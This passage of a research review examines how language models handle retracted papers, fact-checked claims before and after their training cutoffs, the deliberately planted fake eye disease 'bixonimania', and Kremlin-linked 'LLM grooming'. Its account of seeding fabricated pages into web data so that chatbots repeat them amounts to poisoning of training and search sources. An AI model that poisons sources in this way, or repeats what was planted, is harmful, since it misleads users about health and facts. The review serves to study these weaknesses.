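The imbalance also exists in training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma corpus. For 79% of these, nothing in peS2o mentions the retraction. That percentage comes from a sample of 145 papers checked by an AI model. Web pages elsewhere in Dolma may report some of the missing retractions.

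Unlike a page that debunks a myth, a retraction notice may name a paper without stating its finding, so a model could learn that the paper was retracted and still repeat the finding.

### Whether models know that a paper was retracted

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three closed-book models on 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. These papers had drawn more online attention than nearly all other retracted papers, so the models had an unusually good chance of learning about the retractions. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked it to state whether the journal had retracted the paper, explain why, and copy out the retraction notice.

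GPT OSS 120B recognized 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognized 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized 19 (12%).

Although the models missed most retractions, they rarely reported one that hadn't happened. Thelwall asked them the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. When the models had the full text, they wrongly reported a retraction in 55 cases, or 0.11% of usable answers. Nearly half of the replies were unusable because the model gave no answer or ignored the required format. When the models had only the title and abstract, as with the retracted papers, the error rate was about 0.06%.

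The recognition rates may understate what the models had learned. When a model answered "no", it often said that the text provided did not mention a retraction, so it had apparently looked for a notice in the abstract instead of trying to recall one. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to answer "from its title and abstract". Three of the comparison articles turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when given the full text, the models reported the retraction in eight of nine cases.

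### Why the models recognized the same papers

If the three models' answers were independent, the chance that all three would recognize a given paper would be 0.180 × 0.155 × 0.118, or about 0.0033. The expected number out of 161 papers would be about 0.5, but all three recognized the same 14.

| Number of models that recognized the retraction | Papers observed | Papers expected if answers were unrelated |
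|---|---|---|
| Three | 14 | 0.5 |
| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on overlapping texts that report the same retractions. But the models might also be responding to the same scientific flaws in the abstracts.

A follow-up makes that second explanation unlikely. Thelwall gave the models the full text of the comparison articles and asked whether each contained "clear errors" in its research methods, telling them to omit any they were unsure about. Depending on the journal, Gemma reported clear errors in 97 to 100% of articles, GPT OSS in 58 to 95%, and DeepSeek in 58 to 86% of those for which it gave a usable answer. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the alleged errors were wrong, others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and only two seemed plausible. Since the models reported errors in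 most articles but almost never called one retracted, they probably weren't using those errors to decide which papers were retracted.

Training text could still influence the answers even if it didn't report the particular retraction. The retracted papers were famous, and one claimed superconductivity near room temperature, while the comparison articles were ordinary. A model might predict that a sensational paper on a topic known for scandal had been withdrawn. Thelwall would have needed equally contentious unretracted papers to rule this out.

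A test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* suggests that models use an author's reputation to guess whether a paper has been retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 unretracted ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt. When the team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some replies described a paper as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Hedges like these could come from an author's reputation even when nobody has criticized the paper.

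Models' explanations for retractions also suggest that they had learned little about a paper beyond its retraction. Thelwall found that detailed explanations were usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma attributed the superconductivity retraction to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility, but the official notice cited misreported materials, measurements and data processing, along with concerns about the electrical resistance data. Detailed explanations are also poor evidence that a paper was retracted at all, since a model invented a complete notice for one unretracted article, from the wrong journal, alleging plagiarism and mathematical mistakes.

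### When the user doesn't mention retraction

Most people who ask a chatbot about research won't think to ask whether a paper has been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate the quality of 217 well-known papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had drawn serious concerns.

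None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had average scores between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract. These scored 1.01 and 1.13, so ChatGPT could evidently take a retraction notice into account when given one.

The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true.

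| ChatGPT's reply | Share of 610 replies |
|---|---|
| True, or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

If we count the last three rows as hedges, ChatGPT hedged in about a third of its replies. It expressed doubt all ten times for only five claims. Three were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), one was about hearing aids and dementia, and one was about proteins on white blood cells. But it gave positive answers to the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species was a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

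This pattern mostly fits the refutation hypothesis, since people have publicly disputed the COVID-19 claims far more often than the cheetah claim. Thelwall and colleagues note that a developer's rule about public health could produce the same pattern. The claim about white blood cells fits neither explanation well, because it is obscure and has no obvious connection to public health.

These replies are weaker evidence about the falsity hypothesis, because a retracted claim may be true. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or ethical violations, and one journal retracted a paper that had cited an invented disease. In Gracia's count, the notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of papers, falsified or fabricated data for 7%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Thelwall and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out papers retracted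 only for duplication or ethical violations. But even a claim in a fraudulent paper can be true, and the cheetah claim is the only one of the 61 that they identify as demonstrably false.

They also didn't test claims from sound papers for comparison. ChatGPT might hedge on a third of those too. A better test would take retracted claims that later experiments contradicted and compare them with confirmed claims of similar difficulty from the same fields.

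### Newer models and web search

Chatbots did better in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked three chatbots which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in just over 60% of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, without mentioning the retraction, and invented references in 82 answers. None of the three described any of 20 unretracted papers as retracted. ChatGPT supplied links with some answers, so web search probably explains part of its success.

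Search doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). For each paper, they asked for five things: an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper.

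A reply that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if it didn't state that the paper had been retracted. Such wording still warns the reader, so the scores may understate how often the tools hedged.

Ten of the 15 papers were the most cited retracted papers on record, and the other five were recent retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues report that the tools handled both groups equally badly. If it mattered a lot how often a claim had been refuted, the tools should have done better on the most cited papers, which people had presumably discussed far more. But 15 papers are too few to detect a moderate difference.

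The evidence for more recent failures is anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on two topics. For each, it recommended a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. One journal had retracted its paper in 2017 and the other in 2024.

Search should help most when the page the chatbot finds includes the correction. Gracia tested something similar with 59 passages of European Union law whose official text had contained an error that a later notice, called a corrigendum, fixed. When five models answered questions about these passages without documents, 45% of the answers that matched either version gave the erroneous one. Only one answer in 295 was an admission of ignorance. When shown both versions without labels, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version was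 dated and labeled as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time.

The label made the task easy, but the result suggests a remedy. Gracia proposes that people who build training datasets link each affected document to its correction or retraction notice, so that they could remove, replace or flag the document before training. Nobody has tested whether labels in training text would work as well as labels in a prompt.

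### Comparing recognition with press coverage

None of these studies directly compares how well models recognize a retraction with how much coverage the retraction received. The closest evidence comes from Thelwall and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.062 (95% interval −0.199 to 0.090) between ChatGPT's quality scores and the papers' rank by online attention. But the attention figures combine enthusiastic reports of a finding with reports of its retraction, and these should affect a model in opposite ways.

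A researcher could make the comparison with the 161 papers from the 2026 study:

1. Collect news articles, blog posts and other web pages about each paper. Count those that report the retraction or reject the finding (R) and those that repeat the finding without a warning (A).
2. Make the same counts in Dolma, and add an OLMo model to the test, since its training text is public.
3. Give each model only the title and authors, and ask several times what it remembers about the paper's status.
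4. Add unretracted papers that match on journal, year and amount of coverage, including some that scientists have strongly criticized. Peng and colleagues matched 3,851 retracted papers with unretracted ones in a similar way.
5. For the retracted papers, estimate how recognition changes with log(1 + R) and log(1 + A), allowing for the year of and reason for the retraction.

In the first step, someone would have to judge what each document says about the finding, rather than treat everything before the retraction as support and everything after it as criticism. Serghiou and colleagues read the tweets about eight popular papers and found no negative ones from before the retraction. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that most mentions before retraction were negative. That study scored sentiment with a word list, which could mistake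 a grim subject for criticism of the paper.

If refutations help models learn about a retraction, recognition should rise with R. If the balance between refutations and assertions matters, as it seemed to in Jia and colleagues' study of medical claims, recognition should also fall as A rises.

The sample is large enough to detect only a fairly strong effect. GPT OSS recognized 29 papers and missed 132. If each recognized paper were paired with each missed one, and the recognized paper had more retraction coverage in two-thirds of the pairs, a simple comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All 161 papers are famous, so adding retractions with almost no coverage would make any effect easier to detect.

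The researcher should then ask about each finding without naming the paper. A model might identify a paper on green coffee extract as retracted and still state, without a caveat, that the extract reduces obesity.

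## Fact-checked claims from before and after a model's training cutoff

A false claim that first appears after a model's training cutoff has no refutations in the model's training text. If models reject falsehoods because they learned refutations, they should do worse on claims that fact-checkers reviewed after the cutoff. Fact-checking sites date their articles, so researchers can test this on thousands of claims.

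If models do worse on claims from after their training cutoff, that wouldn't prove they rely on refutations, because their training text lacks the claims themselves as well as the refutations, as it did for EchoMist's 2025 claims. But if models reject new falsehoods as reliably as old ones, and still accept true claims, they can't depend on published refutations.

### Two opposite results

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, introduced FactSpan, a collection of 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. They asked five models to label each claim "true", "false" or "no verdict", without giving them any evidence. Most of the models they could compare were more accurate on claims from after the model's training cutoff than on earlier claims.

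Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, found the opposite. They tested seven models on about 6,000 claims, and all seven did worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024.

| Benchmark | Model | Measure | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSpan | GPT-4o | Accuracy | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| FactSpan | GPT-3.5 | Accuracy | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| FactSpan | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 63.33% | 68.55% |
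| RealFactBench | GPT-4o | Macro-F1 | 70.07% | 48.74% |
| RealFactBench | GPT-4o | MCC | 0.405 | −0.022 |
| RealFactBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Macro-F1 | 72.91% | 64.36% |

These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for working out what such comparisons measure.

GPT-4o's scores of 70.07% and 48.74% are macro-F1 scores, although Yang and colleagues describe the drop as a fall in accuracy. The F1 score for the label "false" combines the share of claims a model calls false that really are false with the share of all false claims that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "true", so true claims count for half of the result even if they are rare. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between a model's verdicts and the correct labels. An MCC near zero means that GPT-4o rejected true claims from 2025 at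 about the same rate as false ones.

### How accuracy can rise as knowledge runs out

In Lu and Setiawan's test of Qwen3-14B, hiding the names in the claims raised the model's rejection of false claims from 85% to 94% and cut its acceptance of true ones from 42% to 13%. The model should respond similarly to claims about events after its training cutoff, since it can't recognize those events either.

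The table applies these rates to sets of claims with different shares of false ones.

| | Recognizes events, 68% of claims false | Doesn't recognize events, 68% false | Doesn't recognize events, 90% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 68% | 86% |
| Macro-F1 | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| MCC | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

In the last column, accuracy is 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 13%, or about 86%. From the first column to the last, the model loses most of its ability to tell true claims from false ones, and macro-F1 and MCC both fall, but accuracy rises by 15 points. A model that answers "false" whenever it doesn't recognize an event could therefore produce both the rise in FactSpan and the fall in RealFactBench. At the rates in the last two columns, a ten-point increase in the share of false claims would be enough to match GPT-4o's gain in FactSpan.

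FactSpan's sources make such an increase plausible. Its claims up to 2020 come from X-Fact, an older collection, and the later ones from ClaimReview, a format that fact-checkers use to publish verdicts in machine-readable form. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 0.3% of ClaimReview entries yielded a claim that was both true and free of misleading omissions. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) tested a fact-checking system on another recent collection of fact-checks, in which 221 of 5,000 claims were true.

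The sizes of the gains also fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 gained 13.7 points and GPT-4o only 7.9. Most claims from before GPT-3.5's September 2021 cutoff come from X-Fact, while those from before GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff also include about three years of ClaimReview. Saju and colleagues don't report the share of false labels in each period, but anyone could calculate it from their public data.

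The share of false labels probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-3.5 did better on newer claims. In a regression that controlled for the fact-checkers' labels, its odds of giving a correct verdict were 9.8% higher for each year that a claim was more recent.

Rothermel and colleagues removed the problem by balancing the benchmark's labels, using language models to rewrite false claims as true ones. Performance still dropped on claims published after the models' cutoffs. This supports the result in RealFactBench and suggests that models do lose some ability to judge claims from after their cutoffs.

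The decline in performance after the cutoff may mainly affect true claims. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study that found no abrupt drop at the cutoff and another that found a decline only for true claims. A model that tended to call unfamiliar claims false would produce the second result. It would warn people about many unrefuted falsehoods, but it would warn them about new truths almost as often.

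### Withheld verdicts

GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of FactSpan's claims. Its overall accuracy of 73.31% must exclude those claims, because it judged only 57% of the total. Across all claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on about 42%. GPT-3.5 gave no verdict on 17% of the claims and Llama 3.1 8B on 10%.

RealFactBench's scores also seem to leave out "unknown" answers. GPT-4o answered "unknown" on 29% of the 2025 claims. If these answers had counted as errors, and were about equally common for true and false claims, an MCC near zero would have kept its macro-F1 below about 42%, but it was 48.74%. So the way the two studies scored missing verdicts probably doesn't explain why they disagree.

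The two studies gave the models different instructions. Yang and colleagues told them to answer "unknown" only if no evidence was available, and GPT-4o did so for 17% of all claims. In FactSpan, the models could answer "no verdict" whenever they couldn't reach one, so GPT-4o could avoid more of the difficult claims. Among claims from after its training cutoff, it may have answered mainly the outlandish ones, for which "false" was usually right.

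Refusals were more common for newer claims. In RealFactBench, GPT-4o's rate of "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. Saju and colleagues ran an additional test on 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 51.6% of these, up from 43.0% in the main test, and GPT-3.5's rate rose from 16.6% to 34.7%.

This is some evidence against the worry that models pass on unrefuted falsehoods without warning. But neither study reports whether refusals were more common for false claims than for true ones. If refusals were equally common for both, a user could learn from one only that the claim was unfamiliar to the model.

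The models were also asked to fact-check the claims. The EchoMist results suggest that a model may warn someone who asks whether a new rumor is true, but not someone who already believes it.

### Later training and old events

A model can learn about events that happened after its stated cutoff if its developer trains it further. Saju and colleagues suggest this may have helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI has documented adding later data to its models. They used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, more than two years after its stated cutoff.

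A claim made after the cutoff can still concern an earlier event, so Saju and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 3,033 newer claims by whether judging them required knowledge of an event after the cutoff. GPT-4o was 83.5% accurate on claims that required such knowledge and 81.7% accurate on the rest. GPT-3.5 was 74.6% and 75.1% accurate, respectively. Claims about earlier events therefore don't explain the models' accuracy on the newer claims. Later training probably doesn't either, because the model versions named in the study came out before August 2024, when the newer claims began.

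GPT-4o judged only 917 of the 1,970 claims that required newer knowledge. It got 766 right, which is 83.5% of those it judged but only 39% of the total. It withheld a verdict on 53% of these claims, compared with about 48% of the claims that older knowledge could settle, so its refusals had little to do with whether the necessary facts were in its training text.

RealFactBench has a related weakness because it mixes general knowledge, rumors and news events. GPT-4o's MCC was close to zero (−0.001) across all event claims, so if the 2025 claims are mostly about events, the type of claim may explain part of the decline.

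### Rejecting falsehoods without knowing the facts

Models may be able to reject new falsehoods because of how they sound. All five models in FactSpan were more accurate on claims phrased as opinions than on claims stated as facts. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 78.8% of the opinions and 64.8% of the factual statements. One of the opinions is a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must therefore come from a laboratory. Saju and colleagues suggest that models judge claims partly by their tone, formality and plausibility. The opinions may also be false more often, which would favor a model that tends to answer "false".

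*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MisBench, which tests models on falsehoods the researchers made up. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, replaced one part of each with something wrong, and had Llama 3 70B write passages of about 500 words presenting the false versions as true. The models' training text is unlikely to contain refutations of these falsehoods, although it may contain the correct facts.

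Peng and colleagues tested each model on the original fact, then asked it whether the false passage was misinformation. The table shows how often some of the models classified passages with the simplest kind of factual error as misinformation.

| Model | Knew the original fact | Didn't know the original fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.5% | 67.3% |
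| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 9.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that models can identify falsehoods from context and inconsistencies, even without knowing the relevant fact. But the scores cover only false passages, so a model that called every passage misinformation would score 100%. The Qwen results suggest that a model's general tendency to call passages misinformation strongly affects its score. The 3-billion-parameter model scored far higher than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, which greater knowledge can't plausibly explain.

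The difference between the two columns is more informative, because a habit of saying "misinformation" should affect both. Knowing the fact made these models 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to reject the false version, so a model can use what it knows to reject a falsehood that nobody has refuted, though the effect is modest. Researchers could measure how often models reject the truth by using the MisBench passages that state the correct facts.

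In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 240 false claims about events after October 2023, GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, and collected 40 true claims about the same events. GPT-4o-mini, answering as various simulated US adults, then rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

On average, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap was 1.27 points for false claims when it reported general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points when it reported no factual basis. This is close to a direct test of unrefuted falsehoods. Related knowledge seems to help a model recognize them, as the falsity hypothesis allows, but without it the model can hardly distinguish them from true claims. However, "general knowledge" could still include refutations of similar older claims.

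GPT-4o-mini had mostly failed to use clues in the wording. The researchers described to it persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, and reminded it that using these tactics doesn't make a claim false. The gap for claims with no factual basis then rose from 0.28 to 1.66 points.

Without the reminder, the description led Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate true claims as less believable, and the model's gap for such claims fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Wording can thus lower a model's ratings of true claims, and it is also unlikely to help with a wrong date in a local history, which isn't written to persuade.

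### Languages with much and little fact-checking

If models depend on refutations, they should generally do better in languages that have more fact-checks. GPT-3.5's results in FactSpan don't follow that pattern.

| Language | Claims in FactSpan | GPT-3.5's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 1,043 | 12.5% |
| German | 2,294 | 17.1% |
| Polish | 1,660 | 41.9% |
| Arabic | 1,857 | 46.0% |
| Serbian | 804 | 49.9% |

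Arabic has more claims than Dutch, but its error rate is nearly four times as high. Arabic also accounted for 13.7% of the 214,646 fact-checks that Guo and colleagues used to identify persuasion tactics, the largest share after English.

The number of fact-checks in a language only roughly indicates which refutations a model has learned, because models can also draw on English documents, as OLMo did. English documents should help more with international rumors than with claims about local politics.

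The kinds of claims also differ. GPT-3.5 got 67.6% of verdicts wrong on Serbian claims about the economy and environment that were stated as facts and made before 2019, but only 5.2% wrong on German opinions about health from after 2019. The German claims presumably include many falsehoods about COVID-19, which are both outlandish and heavily refuted.

One of FactSpan's Serbian claims is that Serbia's farm exports rose by 40% in early 2011. Fact-checkers rated it true, but GPT-3.5 called it false. If many of the Serbian economic claims are similar, a tendency to answer "false" could explain an error rate worse than guessing. Comparing how often GPT-3.5 rejects true and false claims in each language would show whether it does.

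### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the closed-book comparison with the leading models of late 2026. The study by He and colleagues covers the newest models with comparable results, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

He and colleagues collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025, after the stated cutoffs of four of the six models they tested. The other two have no published cutoff. Each model wrote a fact-checking article about each claim without web search. The researchers then compared the evidence in these articles with the evidence professional fact-checkers had used.

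The models' evidence closely matched the professionals' for 17 to 29% of the new claims, depending on the model. All six models matched less well on these claims than on a set from 2020 and earlier. But this measure may partly reflect general knowledge or style. GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff is almost two years earlier than GPT-5.2's, had close matches for more of the new claims.

Some of the close matches concerned old events. In December 2025, fact-checkers confirmed that an English town had canceled its 2022 New Year's Eve fireworks for the sake of a walrus. Another claim was that Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. This claim was new, but a model noted in its article that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. This case resembles that of the bridge whose supposed opening date conflicts with its engineer's year of birth.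 It shows that a model can identify a false claim from other facts before it has learned any refutation, at least when someone asks for a fact-check.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web and give verdicts. Accuracy was 5 to 11 percentage points lower on claims without a close match, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the six models. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 71.4% on claims with a close match and 60.9% on the others. All the claims came from the same three months, so changes over time can't explain the difference, but it might reflect different shares of false claims in the two groups.

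That share also makes the scores on the hardest claims difficult to interpret. Of the 154 claims for which no model's evidence matched on any of the measures, 68% were false, so always answering "false" would have scored higher than all six models, the best of which scored 63.6%.

A better test of the refutation hypothesis would use falsehoods that spread before a model's cutoff but fact-checkers first addressed after it, so that the training text would contain the assertions without the refutations. A researcher could compare these falsehoods with equally plausible ones that spread at the same time but were refuted before the cutoff, and include true claims to measure how often the model hedges on them.

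The researcher would have to measure when each model's knowledge ends, because stated cutoffs can be misleading. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tested models for use in financial research, found that Llama 3.3 70B's factual accuracy fell to chance ten quarters before its stated cutoff. The model's self-reported knowledge of events extended seven quarters past that point.

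## Chatbots with web search, before and after a debunking appears

A chatbot with web search can retrieve a refutation within hours of publication, but a model without search can't draw on it until the developer retrains the model. Researchers can therefore ask a chatbot with search about the same false claim before and after someone debunks it. The claim is equally false and implausible both times, so neither property can explain a change in the answer.

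### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Developers train most language models partly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, so she planted information about the disease where she expected Common Crawl to pick it up.

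Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. The papers were obvious fakes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The text included the words "this entire paper is made up" and described the participants as "fifty made-up individuals". The acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

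According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, Osmanovic Thunström chose the disease's name because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition. Someone with a little medical knowledge could therefore have recognized from the name, before anyone exposed the hoax, that the disease was invented. A fair test of the falsity hypothesis requires a claim that can be recognized as false before it is debunked.

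| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributes it to blue light |
| 26 April and 6 May 2024 | The two preprints appear |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then a few days later describes it as real |
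| 30 March 2026 | The journal *Cureus* retracts a paper that cited the fake research |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |

Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000 people, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit the disease. But when Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

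The earliest chatbot answers about the disease were reportedly given before the papers appeared, so they don't fit the usual news account, in which chatbots believed papers that stated their own content was false. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and NDTV gives the same date for Gemini's. If those dates are right, both chatbots answered 13 days before the first preprint appeared, when the only pages about the disease were blog posts. ChatGPT's answers of March 2026 are better evidence on whether chatbots believe such papers, since the papers had come out almost two years earlier.

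### Training, search or the user's own question

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to follow information through training, but the first answers can't have come from training. On 13 April the oldest blog post was four weeks old, and developers take much longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. If Copilot and Gemini used the posts at all, they must have found them through web search. Answers from 2025 and 2026 could have come from training or search. Asking the same models with search switched off would have shown which, but nobody seems to have published that test.

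Some answers may have been based only on the user's question. Copilot's reply began "Bixonimania is indeed", which suggests that the user had mentioned the name first. Models readily elaborate on made-up medical terms in a prompt. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 patient descriptions written by physicians. Each contained one fabricated detail, such as a nonexistent disease, lab test or physical sign. The models elaborated on that detail 50 to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt.

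In tests by Omar and colleagues, a cautionary prompt reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. So it seems that GPT-4o could often doubt a made-up detail but didn't do so unprompted. But the prompt may also have made the models doubt real terms. Checking this would require a matching set of descriptions with real but rare diseases.

Training text should neither assert nor refute the fabricated details. If rarity alone made models cautious, they should have been very cautious here, as Claude was when it declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. The models failed slightly more often on short descriptions, where a false detail should be easier to notice, which makes it less likely that they failed because they overlooked an unfamiliar name among many other details.

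Newer models may be no better. The software vendor Respan reports that GPT-5 had a 65% failure rate on the same test in a 2026 follow-up, higher than GPT-4o's.

Invented terms are useful for studying hedging because any substantive detail a model gives about them is unsupported, so researchers don't have to check afterward whether an answer was justified. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist.

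A larger medical study comes closer to comparing refuted and unrefuted falsehoods. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes more than a million prompts to nine models, with results published in February 2026. Some prompts contained hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, and others contained common health myths from Reddit. The models could repeat false claims from either. People have presumably refuted the myths much more often than the fabricated recommendations, but discharge summaries also sound more authoritative than Reddit posts, so either could explain a difference in failure rates. To separate the two effects, a study would have to put both kinds of claim into both kinds of text.

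According to Smithsonian magazine, some chatbots mentioned bixonimania in reply to questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light. If those questions didn't name the disease, the chatbots must have gotten the name from something the team, or someone citing the team, had written.

### What changed after the exposure

*Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* (Tangermann) describes two answers that ChatGPT gave in March 2026, before *Nature* exposed the hoax. In the first, ChatGPT hedged on a false claim that hardly anyone had refuted. It may have hedged because the disease's name made no medical sense, or because its search found the fake papers, which stated that they were made up. ChatGPT reversed itself within days, so neither answer is good evidence of how it would usually have answered.

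By then, researchers at an institute in Mullana, India, had cited the fake papers in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since the *Cureus* paper described the disease without the fake papers' jokes and disclaimers. The paper's retraction notice mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

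NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, but it quotes none of the new answers. Google attributed Gemini's original answer to an earlier model. OpenAI said its technology had gotten better at providing accurate medical information. A simpler explanation is that searching for the name now returns articles about a hoax. The preprint server has also removed both papers, so the main assertions disappeared from the web as refutations multiplied. Nobody seems to have tested systematically which of these changes mattered.

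Bixonimania has now been publicly refuted. Models with training cutoffs well after April 2026 will have learned about it mainly as a hoax, so only older models with search turned off are still suitable for the original test.

### Data voids and Kremlin claims

A search for "bixonimania" in late March 2024 could have returned little except the team's own writing. The term was then an extreme case of a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, examined whether data voids also explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda.

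The rival explanation is "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods so that models learn them in training or find them through search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued for this explanation in March 2025, reporting that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or its coding rules, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also object that it grouped answers that flagged a false claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it.

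An audit on 22 April 2025 tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the websites that ordinary users see. Each chatbot received 13 prompts, four times each in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the other five closely followed Pravda stories with details too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked.

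Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

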